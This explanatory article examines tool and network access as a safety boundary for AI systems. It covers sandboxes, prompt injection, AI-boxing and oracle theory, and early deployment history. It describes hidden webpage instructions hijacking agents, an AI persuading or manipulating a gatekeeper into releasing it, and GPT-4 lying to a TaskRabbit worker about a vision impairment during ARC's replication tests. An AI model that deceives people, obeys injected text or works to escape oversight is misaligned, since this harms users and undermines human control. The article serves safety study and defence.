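# Tool and Network Access as a Safety Boundary in AI Deployment Decisions

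## What tools and network access let a model do

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Tool and network access is whatever an AI company or its customers build around the model so that this text has effects, such as a browser, a place to run code, or a link to someone's email or an airline's booking system. Since the first browsing models of 2021, AI companies have treated this access as something that raises or limits a model's risk, and have partly based their decisions on it about what to release, to whom, and with which functions switched off. The cautious extreme is disconnection, in which a model has no tools or no network and can affect the world only through the text people read. OpenAI's dots, personal agents launched for consumers in September 2026, are at the other extreme. Each has a cloud computer and a browser and can connect to more than 4,000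 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

### How text becomes action

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced ChatGPT's first connections to outside services, explains that a model by itself can only output text, and that some other process has to follow any instructions the text contains. A tool is a program outside the model, such as a browser, a code interpreter or a company's service, that carries out requests the model writes.

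OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* illustrates a tool call with a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's software sends the model the question and a list of tools, with each tool's name, a description of what it does and the inputs it needs. The tool "get_weather" needs a location. The model receives all of this as text, in a format it was trained on. It then writes a short structured request instead of an answer, giving the name "get_weather" and the location "Paris". The developer's software extracts the request, runs the weather program and sends the result back to the model along with everything that came before. The model writes either the answer the user sees or another request.

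Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." If a model writes a request to delete every file on a computer, nothing is deleted unless a program executes the request. That program is therefore the natural place for a limit. It can refuse a request, hold it until a person approves, or lack the function needed to carry it out. Anthropic executes web searches and some code on its own servers, but the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers wrote and run, so the company that trained the model directly controls only part of what the model reaches.

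An agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and continues until the task ends. In Anthropic's version, the loop continues while the model's replies contain tool requests and stops when a reply contains none or something else interrupts it. One question can trigger a dozen searches, each depending on the results of the last. The user may see none of the intermediate steps, and an error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

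An affordance is an opportunity to act that a setting gives a model, whether or not the model is able to use it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests and safeguards at release, gives an example. Operator was an early agent that worked a browser by looking at screenshots and moving a cursor. In one test, it had to find a DNA sequence in a public archive and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never reported the letters correctly, because it could not read them accurately from the screenshots. A model can also have an ability without the affordance, as when it writes excellent code but has nowhere to run it. OpenAI later gave its o3 model the same kind of browser access, and the *o3 CUA system card* notes that taking actions in the real world brought "novel risks compared to o3".

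### Six forms of access

Network access is the ability of a model, or of code it runs, to send requests to other computers, potentially including any on the open internet. Developers restrict it mainly with sandboxes and allowlists. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to contain the effects of code or actions. An allowlist is a list of the only addresses or services that a sandboxed system may contact.

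| Form of access | What the model can change outside the conversation |
|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing directly; a person has to act on the text |
| Read-only browsing | Very little; websites receive its requests for pages |
| Code execution without network | Files inside the sandbox, and whatever a person takes out of it |
| Calls to chosen services | Whatever those services accept: a message, a record, a refund |
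| Logged-in browser | Almost anything the user could change on the same sites |
| Terminal with open internet | Files and programs on its machine, and any computer online that accepts its requests |

The order is approximate. Running code in a sealed sandbox involves less contact with the outside world than even a read-only browser does, but it lets the model do more.

Read-only browsing limits a model to GET requests, which fetch pages from a server. Other types of request send the server something, such as a completed form. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT's 2023 browser to GET requests, which ruled out submitting forms, and judged that this reduced certain risks without eliminating them. Most of the remaining risk comes from the model reading text that strangers wrote.

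The same 2023 release included a Python interpreter that ran without network access, behind a firewall, with temporary disk space and limited computing resources. OpenAI wanted the code to have no unintended effects in the real world, and accepted that a sandbox without internet would be less useful. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar approach for the cloud version of Codex, the company's coding agent. A setup phase may use the network to install software. The system then removes any passwords or keys that the setup needed, and the agent starts work offline by default. When Codex runs on a programmer's own machine, it also has no network access by default, and it may write only to the folder in use. Even offline, it can ruin the programmer's work in that folder.

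What a model can do with a service call depends on the function it calls. OpenAI's examples include a tool that looks up the weather and one that issues refunds, and both appear to the model in much the same form. A browser signed in to the user's accounts isn't limited to a set list of functions. It works on any site built for people, so its limits have to be set in other ways. For Operator, OpenAI blocked some websites, trained the model to refuse stock trades and banking transactions, had it ask before sending an email or completing a purchase, and paused it on email sites whenever the user looked away.

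A terminal is a window for typing commands to a computer, and combined with open internet it gives the widest access on the list. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes narrower settings for Codex in the cloud. Users can pick no internet, an allowlist, or every address, and can also block all requests that send data. The ready-made allowlist has about 70 domains that programmers need for downloading software. One is github.com, where anyone with an account can post code and comments. This kind of allowlist limits where requests can go, but gives a much weaker guarantee about who wrote the text that comes back.

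Products also mix these forms. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, had a browser that could log in to the user's accounts and a terminal that could do little more than download images and certain datasets (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

### Three routes to harm

OpenAI sorted Operator's dangers by whether the user, the model or the website is at fault. It used the same division for ChatGPT agent half a year later. The division is a good one because access affects each type of danger differently.

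A user may give the model a harmful task. OpenAI's example is an order for regulated chemicals, which Operator refused to place. A model that can only produce text cannot place such an order, but it may still explain something dangerous to a person who then does the rest by hand. Tools save that person labour and sometimes reduce the skill they need. OpenAI's *Codex system card* lists the lack of network access, along with training and monitoring, as a safeguard against users who want malicious software.

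The model may also act wrongly on its own because it misunderstands, makes a mistake, or pursues an aim that nobody gave it. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking the user to confirm important steps cut this risk by about 90 percent, although the model asked in only 92 percent of the cases where it should have. These figures describe a model from early 2025 and will not hold for current ones. Disconnecting a model helps with only some of these errors. A model without a mail tool cannot email the wrong person, but a model without an internet connection can still delete files by mistake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes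 how the company's models should behave, illustrates misunderstanding with an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

On the third route, an outsider takes control of the model through what it reads. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that a model reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. It is possible because, in the loop described above, tool results enter the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only material. Training improves its judgement but does not make it reliable. Operator's final version still followed injected instructions in 23 percent of a small set of test scenarios. OpenAI says an attacker might use ChatGPT agent to get private data from a connected account, cause an action the user did not intend, or just produce a wrong answer. The company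 expected the potential damage to be greater than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once, and it switched off ChatGPT's memory at launch so there would be less to steal.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 puts a model misled by a website and a model that misunderstood its task under the same heading, misaligned goals. This is a fair description of the model's behaviour, since it pursues the wrong objective in both cases, but it obscures a difference that matters for decisions about access. Blocking all outside content makes a model nearly safe from prompt injection (the user can still paste in a stranger's text), but it doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes or change the user's intentions.

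### One request in five settings

Suppose someone wants a return flight to Lisbon in early June and three nights in a hotel near the old town, for under 900 dollars.

If the model can only produce text, it proposes an itinerary from what it learned in training. Its prices are out of date, and it may recommend a route the airline has since dropped. The traveller discovers this when trying to book and loses a few minutes.

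Read-only browsing lets the model look up current fares and reviews. It also exposes the model to pages written by hotels and resellers, some of whom want to influence its answer. A page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI systems to rank its hotel first. If the model obeys, the traveller gets a poor recommendation but has not paid anything and can still compare hotels.

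A model with access to a travel company's search and booking functions can book a trip itself. Expedia and KAYAK were among the first companies to build ChatGPT plugins in 2023, and *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that Booking.com now has an agent that books trips. Mistakes that used to be harmless now cost money. If a traveller writes 6/5, which could mean 6 May or 5 June, and the model picks the wrong date, the airline still charges the card. The functions limit the damage, since a booking function cannot read the traveller's mail. The developer can limit it further by offering search without purchase, or by having ordinary code supply the facts it already has, such as the passenger's name. OpenAI recommends that developers do the latter anyway.

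A model with a logged-in browser needs no arrangement with the travel company, because it fills in the same forms as a person would. It does need the traveller's identity and means of payment. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that a companion feature completes purchases once the user approves. All the earlier errors are still possible, but a model reading the hidden sentence on the hotel page can now spend money and may have the traveller's inbox open in another tab. Whoever wrote that sentence could ask for much more than a high ranking. The approval step catches a wrong purchase if the traveller reads the screen before approving, but it does less to prevent the model from sending out private information while it works.

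Both the company that builds an agent and the businesses the agent deals with can limit what it can reach. In November 2026 United Airlines banned unauthorized outside agents from booking flights, checking in passengers or changing accounts, citing security risks and possible violations of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

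A terminal with open internet access would add very little to this errand. The model could write a script to watch fares overnight, but the same hidden sentence could then affect every program and file on the machine.

### Who decides on a release

The developer makes the first decision about whether to deploy a model, largely under rules it wrote itself. These rules form a safety framework, a standing policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that scores "High" on capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that scores "Critical" must have them before further development, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI then publishes the tests and the resulting classification in the model's system card.

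Classifying a model's risk involves judgement. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company also leaves some decisions to users after release. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users of dots choose which apps to connect and define what the agent may do on its own.

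Companies also decide how capable a model to release separately from how much access to give it, and they can restrict one while expanding the other. In late September 2026, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Less than a day later, it unveiled dots, which gave the existing GPT-6 Astra its own computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*.

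## The theoretical case for and against isolating an AI system

The idea of making a program safe by limiting what it can reach is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone could run an untrusted program on private data and be sure it didn't pass the data to anyone else. For example, payroll software written by a stranger has to read a firm's salary records, but the stranger must not learn what they contain.

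### The confinement problem

Lampson listed ways a program could leak data. It could write the data to a file that the program's author can read, or send the author a message. An operating system can block both fairly easily. The bill is harder to block, because the author has to receive it and the program can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect the slowdowns and decode them. Lampson called a path like this, which nobody intended for carrying information, a covert channel.

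Covert channels exist because programs share resources. If two programs use the same processor or disk, each affects how the other runs, and any effect that one can control and the other can observe can carry a message. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, these channels are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs does not remove them. Total isolation, in which the program keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program, would prevent leaks, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical" because even asking the operating system to open a file is a call. The alternative was an operating system that the user trusts to block every channel, although Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. An easier option was to accept some leakage and limit how much each channel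 can carry.

Developers of agents face the same difficulty. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents, describes allowlists of network addresses as necessary but insufficient, because an address that the agent needs may also carry other traffic. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee for the software that runs the loop around a model. This software labels every piece of data by its source, and a computer-checked proof shows that untrusted data cannot influence results the system treats as trusted. However, the proof is "termination-insensitive", so it does not cover what an observer could infer from whether a program finishes.

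Lampson also deliberately allowed the confined program to tell its caller anything, since the caller owns the data. This is harmless with payroll software, but if the program is an AI that might mislead people, the caller needs protection from what it says.

### Boxes and oracles

Proposals to "box" an advanced AI usually put it on isolated hardware and let it communicate with people only through text. In 2002 Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that no amount of hardware security would be enough, because "Humans are not secure." He offered a test to people who were certain they would never release such a system. He played the AI, the sceptic played a gatekeeper, and they talked by text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release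 did not count. Yudkowsky ran the test twice that year, with $10 and then $20 at stake. He persuaded the gatekeeper to release the AI both times, but refused to reveal how.

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is a fair description because nobody else can read the conversations and there were only two volunteers. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* recounts a later game that the gatekeeper also lost. These games make it hard to believe that a gatekeeper's firm intentions are enough, but they do not show how an organisation would do if several people had to agree. In the rules, Yudkowsky listed "input-only access" to the internet through GET requests among the concessions that a real AI could obviously use to escape. OpenAI chose the same restriction for ChatGPT's browser in 2023.

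An oracle is an AI that acts only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that oracles may be safer than other types of advanced AI, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). They did not think oracles were safe. The main objection is that even a perfectly isolated AI affects the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke observe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A skilled enough system might gain its release through feigned benevolence, bribery or blackmail, or by giving advice that eventually leads to its release. An oracle whose answers nobody acted on would avoid this problem, but there would be no reason to build it. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly called systems that let no information out "impossible, or at least pointless", as quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

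### Limiting the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that keep the answers useful while removing the incentive to manipulate whoever reads them. In the first, the counterfactual oracle, the AI usually receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden from people, and an automatic system later compares it with what really happened. The reward is

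R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score whose expected value is highest when o is the best estimate of F. I equals 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. Influencing readers therefore earns the AI nothing.

A drawback of scoring an oracle only on its hidden predictions is that it learns to predict a world in which nobody saw them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, where published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when they were published. The design also needs a real outcome to compare with each hidden prediction. For example, if the oracle predicts whether a medical treatment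 works, someone has to test the treatment even when the prediction stays hidden.

The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a short list of answers, in the extreme case only yes or no. This is close to Lampson's option of limiting what a channel can carry. It fails if harmless answers combine into a dangerous one. Two oracles that each give five bits can together produce a dangerous ten-bit message, unless people can verify and reward the first answer before asking for the second.

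Both designs assume an AI that acts to maximise a reward, and a chatbot does not clearly fit that description. A chatbot that writes pages of prose for millions of readers also produces far more output than a low-bandwidth oracle would.

A more practical reply is to ask only questions whose answers people can check. Sarma and Hay's *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) treats mathematical software as a limited kind of oracle. A reader can check a proof line by line, or have a simple program do it, without trusting whoever wrote it. Few questions have answers that are this easy to check. Checking also protects only honest users from bad answers, and it can even help a user who wants to do harm by confirming that a dangerous recipe works.

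### Proofs that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used a mathematical proof to argue that strict containment would require simulating a program that might itself contain every possible program, which is infeasible. *On Controllability of AI* accepts the proof but notes that it applies only to arbitrary programs.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply similar mathematics to present-day agents and trace the problem to the agents' tools. A language model does a bounded amount of computation in one step, but connecting it to a tool that can run any program removes that bound. Suppose an agent runs program A on the user's input and, if A finishes, runs a dangerous program B. Predicting whether the agent will run B requires predicting whether A will finish,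 and no method can do this for all programs. A method does exist if memory and running time are limited, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists expect that solving large cases of such problems takes impractically long.

These results concern the worst case. A developer can reject every program it cannot verify, but this means rejecting many harmless ones too. The result also applies only to tools that run arbitrary code, not to a function that takes a city and returns the weather. The mathematics is therefore a better argument for narrow tools than against isolation. Narrow tools can still be unsafe in combination. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment in which combined models produced vulnerable code in 43 percent of trials, compared with 3 percent for models working alone.

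### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI without the power to act. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the decision to the driver. A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, calculates the best action and explains it, whereas an agent would carry it out. Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle in a box because a tool has no aims of its own that a box would need to block.

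The proposal requires that programmers can separate planning from execution. With language models, they can do this by leaving out the software that executes the model's requests, so that the system only advises. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan for reaching a goal will often be to put the AI itself to work on it. This makes it tempting to turn the system into an agent, though a person still has to make that change.

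It also requires that the system have no reason to mislead, and Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* is strongest on this point. A chess computer may consider billions of positions before a move, too many to show the user, so a program that explains itself has to select what to tell them. If it selects by the effect on the user, it is already optimising its influence on a person. A program scored on its user's happiness might score well by persuading the user to take drugs. Karnofsky could answer that nobody has to score a program this way, but developers do train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can favour pleasing replies over informative ones.

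The case for isolation also depends on human review. Yudkowsky gives the example of a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a protein that cures cancer, a claim people may be unable to verify for themselves. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, adds that the more people trust a tool, the less they check it. Human approval is then still required but stops very few errors.

Karnofsky also expected advanced AI to work as a tool because most software does. Yudkowsky objected that most software acts without asking. A car, for example, applies stability control without first suggesting it to the driver.

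Gwern argues on economic grounds that a person in the loop becomes the bottleneck. Suppose an agent works for nine minutes and a person spends one minute approving the result. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the approval takes more than half of the total time, and no further improvement in the agent can even double the speed. Businesses that compete on speed will want to drop the approval. This reasoning is persuasive for trading and long programming jobs but less so for booking a flight, where avoiding a wrong ticket is worth a minute's review. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, and cites Drexler (2019) for the opposing view that narrow tools will win economically. Products like OpenAI's dots suggest that Gwern was right about demand, although dots still ask for approval before completing a purchase.

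Gwern also argues that agent AIs will be more intelligent than tool AIs. An agent can match any tool AI by choosing not to act, and it can do better by choosing what to look up, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned from human games of Go, and reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself. Much of this advantage comes from acting during training, so a company can train a model with tools and release it without them, losing mainly what the model could have looked up or calculated while answering.

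### Ability, access and risk

Participants in the tool debate treat agency as a property of the system. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, classifies a system's capabilities by the affordances they depend on. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do in its present setting. Reachable capabilities include whatever it could do after using its present affordances to obtain more. For example, six-digit addition is a reachable capability for a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers itself but can browse to an online calculator.

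Sharkey and colleagues argue that connecting a model to the internet changes its risk without changing the model, so they recommend an audit before any expansion of access. They also count a system's number of users among its affordances. A text-only chatbot with a vast audience is disconnected in that it has no tools, but it still has many ways to affect the world.

The argument for disconnection can now take the form of a simple expression. For any one path to harm,

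risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given ability and access) × harm(access)

and the total risk is the sum over all paths. An attempt here includes a mistake as well as a deliberate act. Removing access makes the product zero if the path runs entirely through what the developer removed, as when a model that might email the wrong person loses its mail tool. Access can also affect the chance of an attempt, as with prompt injection, and it limits the harm, as when a travel agent can search but not buy.

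Disconnecting a model leaves some risk if a person can carry out the remaining steps. In a hypothetical example, 100 people attempt the same harmful task. Five succeed without AI, eight with a text-only model and 20 with a model that has tools. The uplift, or extra success due to the model, is 15 people with tools and three without, so disconnection removes most of it. If the task depended mainly on knowledge, 19 people might succeed with the text-only model, and disconnection would remove almost none of the uplift. In practice, people have misused models that only wrote text.

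Disconnecting a model also protects less if the model is capable enough to regain access. Sharkey and colleagues describe a system whose only link to the world is a terminal used by researchers. If the system can manipulate the researchers into connecting it to the internet, its reachable capabilities are large even though its contextual capabilities are small. A model's actual access, which is what matters, may also differ from what its developers intended. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated tests to the internet.

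### What the theory predicts

If the expression is right, removing tools should nearly eliminate mistaken purchases, messages to the wrong person and hijacking through web pages. It should do much less against users who mainly want an explanation. Experiments that compare people or evaluators using the same model with and without tools should therefore find a large gap on long computer tasks, such as breaking into a network, and a small gap on knowledge questions. A large gap on knowledge questions would mean access matters more than the expression implies.

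Isolation will probably fail mostly through connections that developers permitted, shared or overlooked, since those are the channels Lampson found hardest to list. Gwern's argument implies that companies will keep widening access even when their own tests show remaining risks, and that they will use approval steps less, starting where waiting for a person is the greatest disadvantage.

The benefit of disconnection should also change as models improve. A very weak model does little harm even with tools, while a very strong one might do great harm through text alone or persuade people to give it more access. *AGI Safety Literature Review* similarly says that boxing may fail with highly intelligent systems but still help constrain more limited ones. Disconnection should therefore reduce risk most for models between these extremes, which can use a browser or terminal effectively but can't achieve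 the same results by persuading people.

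## What companies said when they first connected models, 2021 to 2024

OpenAI's first browsing model could do very little online, because OpenAI gave it only ten commands. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 trained to look things up before answering questions, most of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A program showed the model each web page as text and accepted commands such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling, and quoting a passage to use as a reference. It ignored anything else the model wrote.

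### WebGPT and the burden of proof

The model had live web access during training as well as in use, and Nakano and colleagues worried about what it might learn there. They trained it partly on ratings from people who used each answer's references to judge it. Trial-and-error learning from such ratings rewards any action that produces a convincing reference. If the model could fill in forms, for example, it could edit Wikipedia and then cite the edited page. Even if nobody had demonstrated this, training would probably reinforce it once the model stumbled across it. A milder form of the problem already existed, since the ratings rewarded the model for choosing references that raters would find convincing, even if those references were one-sided.

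Nakano and colleagues still judged the risk "very low". The model could affect the outside world only by sending searches to Bing and following existing links. It also seemed far too weak to gain further access on its own, although they accepted, citing a science fiction novel, that a capable enough system might. They proposed that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise as models became more capable, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to give early warning of a model exploiting its access. They did not say what would count as proof or who should judge it.

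The WebGPT paper's discussion of live web access does not mention that a web page might contain instructions for the model. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, judges that WebGPT was easy to hijack in this way because it had no defences. With only ten commands and a ban on forms, though, a hijacked WebGPT could do little worse than give a misleading answer. WebGPT remained a research system, but OpenAI carried the ban over to ChatGPT's browser in 2023.

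### What testers did with GPT-4

By March 2023, OpenAI had a much stronger model, GPT-4, and had asked outsiders to test it with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published that month, reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether early versions of the model could acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and pass tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust.

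The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people online. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself. Barnes, the head of ARC's evaluation team, gives an example in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a 2023 interview. The model could identify the steps of a phishing campaign, but it would send the email before building the fake website that the email linked to. Barnes was more impressed by how quickly it made sense of a complicated set of tools from a written explanation.

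The finding was weaker evidence than it sounds, because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) and never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version to judge the risk reliably, but released GPT-4 anyway. If the burden of proof was supposed to rise with capability, OpenAI tried to meet it with a preliminary test of a weaker model.

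In one famous episode from the test, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a later and fuller account, makes the model look much less independent. ARC's prompt told it to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and supplied a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250. The model had no browser, so a researcher read its commands, clicked and typed for it, and described the pages in text. When a CAPTCHA kept the model out of the new account, it proposed passing the problem to a copy of itself. The researcher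 replaced this with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved two, but the second had expired by the time the model came back with the answer. However, the model, not a researcher, wrote the lie about the vision impairment.

In this episode the model reached the web only through a researcher who read its text and acted on it. That would normally count as disconnection, but it offered little protection here because the researcher's job was to carry out the model's commands, and a person who passes on requests without judging them is in effect a tool. According to Barnes, ARC had a person do the browsing because it expected real browsing tools soon and did not think the substitution would change its conclusions much.

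### Should the testers have given it this access?

Critics argued online that ARC should not have given a model with unknown abilities a cloud server and contact with people who did not know they were dealing with an AI. Biologists do not release a new virus to find out whether it is dangerous, and if GPT-4 had been able to escape, the test itself might have let it out.

ARC's defenders replied that a researcher supervised the model's actions and would have stopped anything unsafe. They also pointed out that OpenAI's staff and business partners already had access to GPT-4 under looser supervision, and that the public was about to get it. The realistic alternative was a release without any such test. This defence seems right for GPT-4, but it gets weaker as models improve, because supervisors can only stop messages they recognise as dangerous.

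ARC's evaluation team, which later became the separate organisation METR, accepted that its experiments could cause harm. METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* describes a committee meant to help hold the team to account, and a rule that the team should impose risks only if they are small compared with those that AI developers impose and bring enough benefit. The rule is sensible for any single test, but it lets testers take more risk whenever developers do. The critics were right to ask about the computers as well as the supervisors, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests later showed.

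### Chemistry tools

Another of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools, including a search of scientific papers, a database of molecules, a program that proposed changes to a compound, and a function for buying chemicals. The task was to find and buy an unpatented compound similar to a leukemia drug. One tool returned an error because GPT-4 had entered a compound's name instead of its structure in a special notation, so GPT-4 used another tool to get the notation. It found alternatives that were for sale, and OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

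The tester then tried to buy one. The supplier, not OpenAI, controlled the last check on the purchase. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had made a mistake or knew that the tester worked with a university.

GPT-4 was useful for some of this work even without tools. Testers compared it with ordinary search engines on questions about unconventional weapons, and in some cases it shortened the research by several hours without loss of accuracy. Its longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and OpenAI concluded that the model alone was not enough to produce a weapon. The chemistry tools added the ability to check a compound against a database or catalogue and then act on the result.

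When GPT-4 came out, ChatGPT users could only exchange text with it, though programmers who paid for direct access could already connect it to their own software. OpenAI began lifting the restriction for ChatGPT users nine days after the release. OpenAI's summary of its safeguards covers filtered training data, trained refusals and monitoring, but does not present the lack of tools as a safeguard.

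### Plugins

When OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, it warned that they might take harmful or unintended actions, help people defraud or abuse others, and extend the consequences of the model's mistakes to new areas. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and spam, get around safety restrictions, misuse information sent to them, and carry out prompt injection.

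OpenAI tightly limited the tools it ran itself, a read-only browser and a Python interpreter with no internet access. The browser could not submit forms, because OpenAI thought transactions left more room for security and safety problems. It took its search results from Bing, partly to benefit from Microsoft's filtering, and ran separately from OpenAI's other systems. It also identified itself to websites, followed their requests to keep automated visitors out, and limited how much traffic it sent. Users could still upload files to the interpreter, download the results, and take them anywhere. OpenAI called the interpreter's lack of internet access "the right initial tradeoff", which suggests that it expected to change this later.

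In the same announcement, OpenAI also described third-party plugins as "a safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world." A company described its service in a short file, the user switched the plugin on, and the model could then send requests to the service. The first twelve partners included the grocery service Instacart, the messaging service Slack, and Zapier, which links other apps. OpenAI's browser could not fill in an order form, but an outside company could build a plugin that accepted orders directly. The limits therefore applied to the browser and the interpreter, while other companies decided what their services would let the model do.

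A plugin that books a restaurant table is easier to check than a browser that works on any site, and users had to choose which plugins to enable. But *LLM Platform Security* (2023), a security study of ChatGPT's plugins, pointed out that any third party might have developed them, so users and OpenAI could not assume they were trustworthy. Plugins also communicated with the model in ordinary language, which can be misunderstood.

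OpenAI also limited the number of people exposed. It began with a small group of paying users and developers from a waiting list, and planned to widen access as it learned from real use. A small rollout limits the total damage and makes a flaw easier to fix, but it does not protect an early user who enables a bad plugin.

Many critics worried more about where plugins would lead than about the plugins themselves. *ChatGPT plugins the beginning of the end*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that developers would build language models into everything and let them act on their own. One commenter was shocked that after years of debate about whether an AI could escape from a box, OpenAI had put this one outside the box from the start. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *Nervous About ChatGPT?*, argued that real-world tools would make models far more capable and that companies and regulators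 needed to act before this happened. They noted that only two weeks after GPT-4 came out, Microsoft researchers had announced a plan to compile millions of such tools.

Programmers could connect GPT-4 to tools without OpenAI's plugins, as Auto-GPT, an outside project that ran the model in a loop, soon showed. Plugins let people who could not program connect it too, through an official product that they had reason to trust.

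OpenAI's announcement gave no date for lifting either limit. The company released Operator, a browser agent that filled in forms, in early 2025. It kept its restrictions on code for longer, and the terminal in ChatGPT agent still had very little network access in July 2025.

### Claude uses a computer

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could use an ordinary computer. It looked at screenshots, counted how many pixels to move the cursor, clicked and typed. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that developers had previously built special tools for their models, whereas this model could use the software people already had. As a result, a company no longer had to build a plugin before a model could use its service.

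Anthropic kept the model off the internet during this training for safety reasons, a stricter rule than OpenAI had used for WebGPT. This prevented the model from learning harmful tricks on live websites. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and the skill carried over to other software surprisingly quickly, so the restriction doesn't seem to have limited the model's abilities much. But the restriction covered only training. From the first day of the public beta, customers could run the model on computers connected to the internet, and Anthropic warned them that it might encounter prompt injections there.

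Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* recommends that customers run the model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from their real one), limit access to sensitive data, allow internet access only to the domains the task requires, and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. Anthropic monitored for misuse but left customers to apply these precautions, whereas OpenAI had built the limits on its 2023 browser and interpreter into the tools themselves. With a US election approaching, Anthropic also set up systems to nudge the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. It gave no end date for these measures.

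Anthropic also considered whether computer use changed the model's risk level. It kept the model at AI Safety Level 2 in its safety framework, below the levels meant for models that pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic reasoned that using a computer would not greatly increase the risk from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons unless the model also had enough knowledge and skill. This fits the idea that access multiplies ability. For hacking, Anthropic argued that people who needed a model to operate their tools probably lacked the additional knowledge to be an extreme threat. That argument is less convincing, because a better model could supply the knowledge too. Anthropic limited its conclusions to models at this level of capability.

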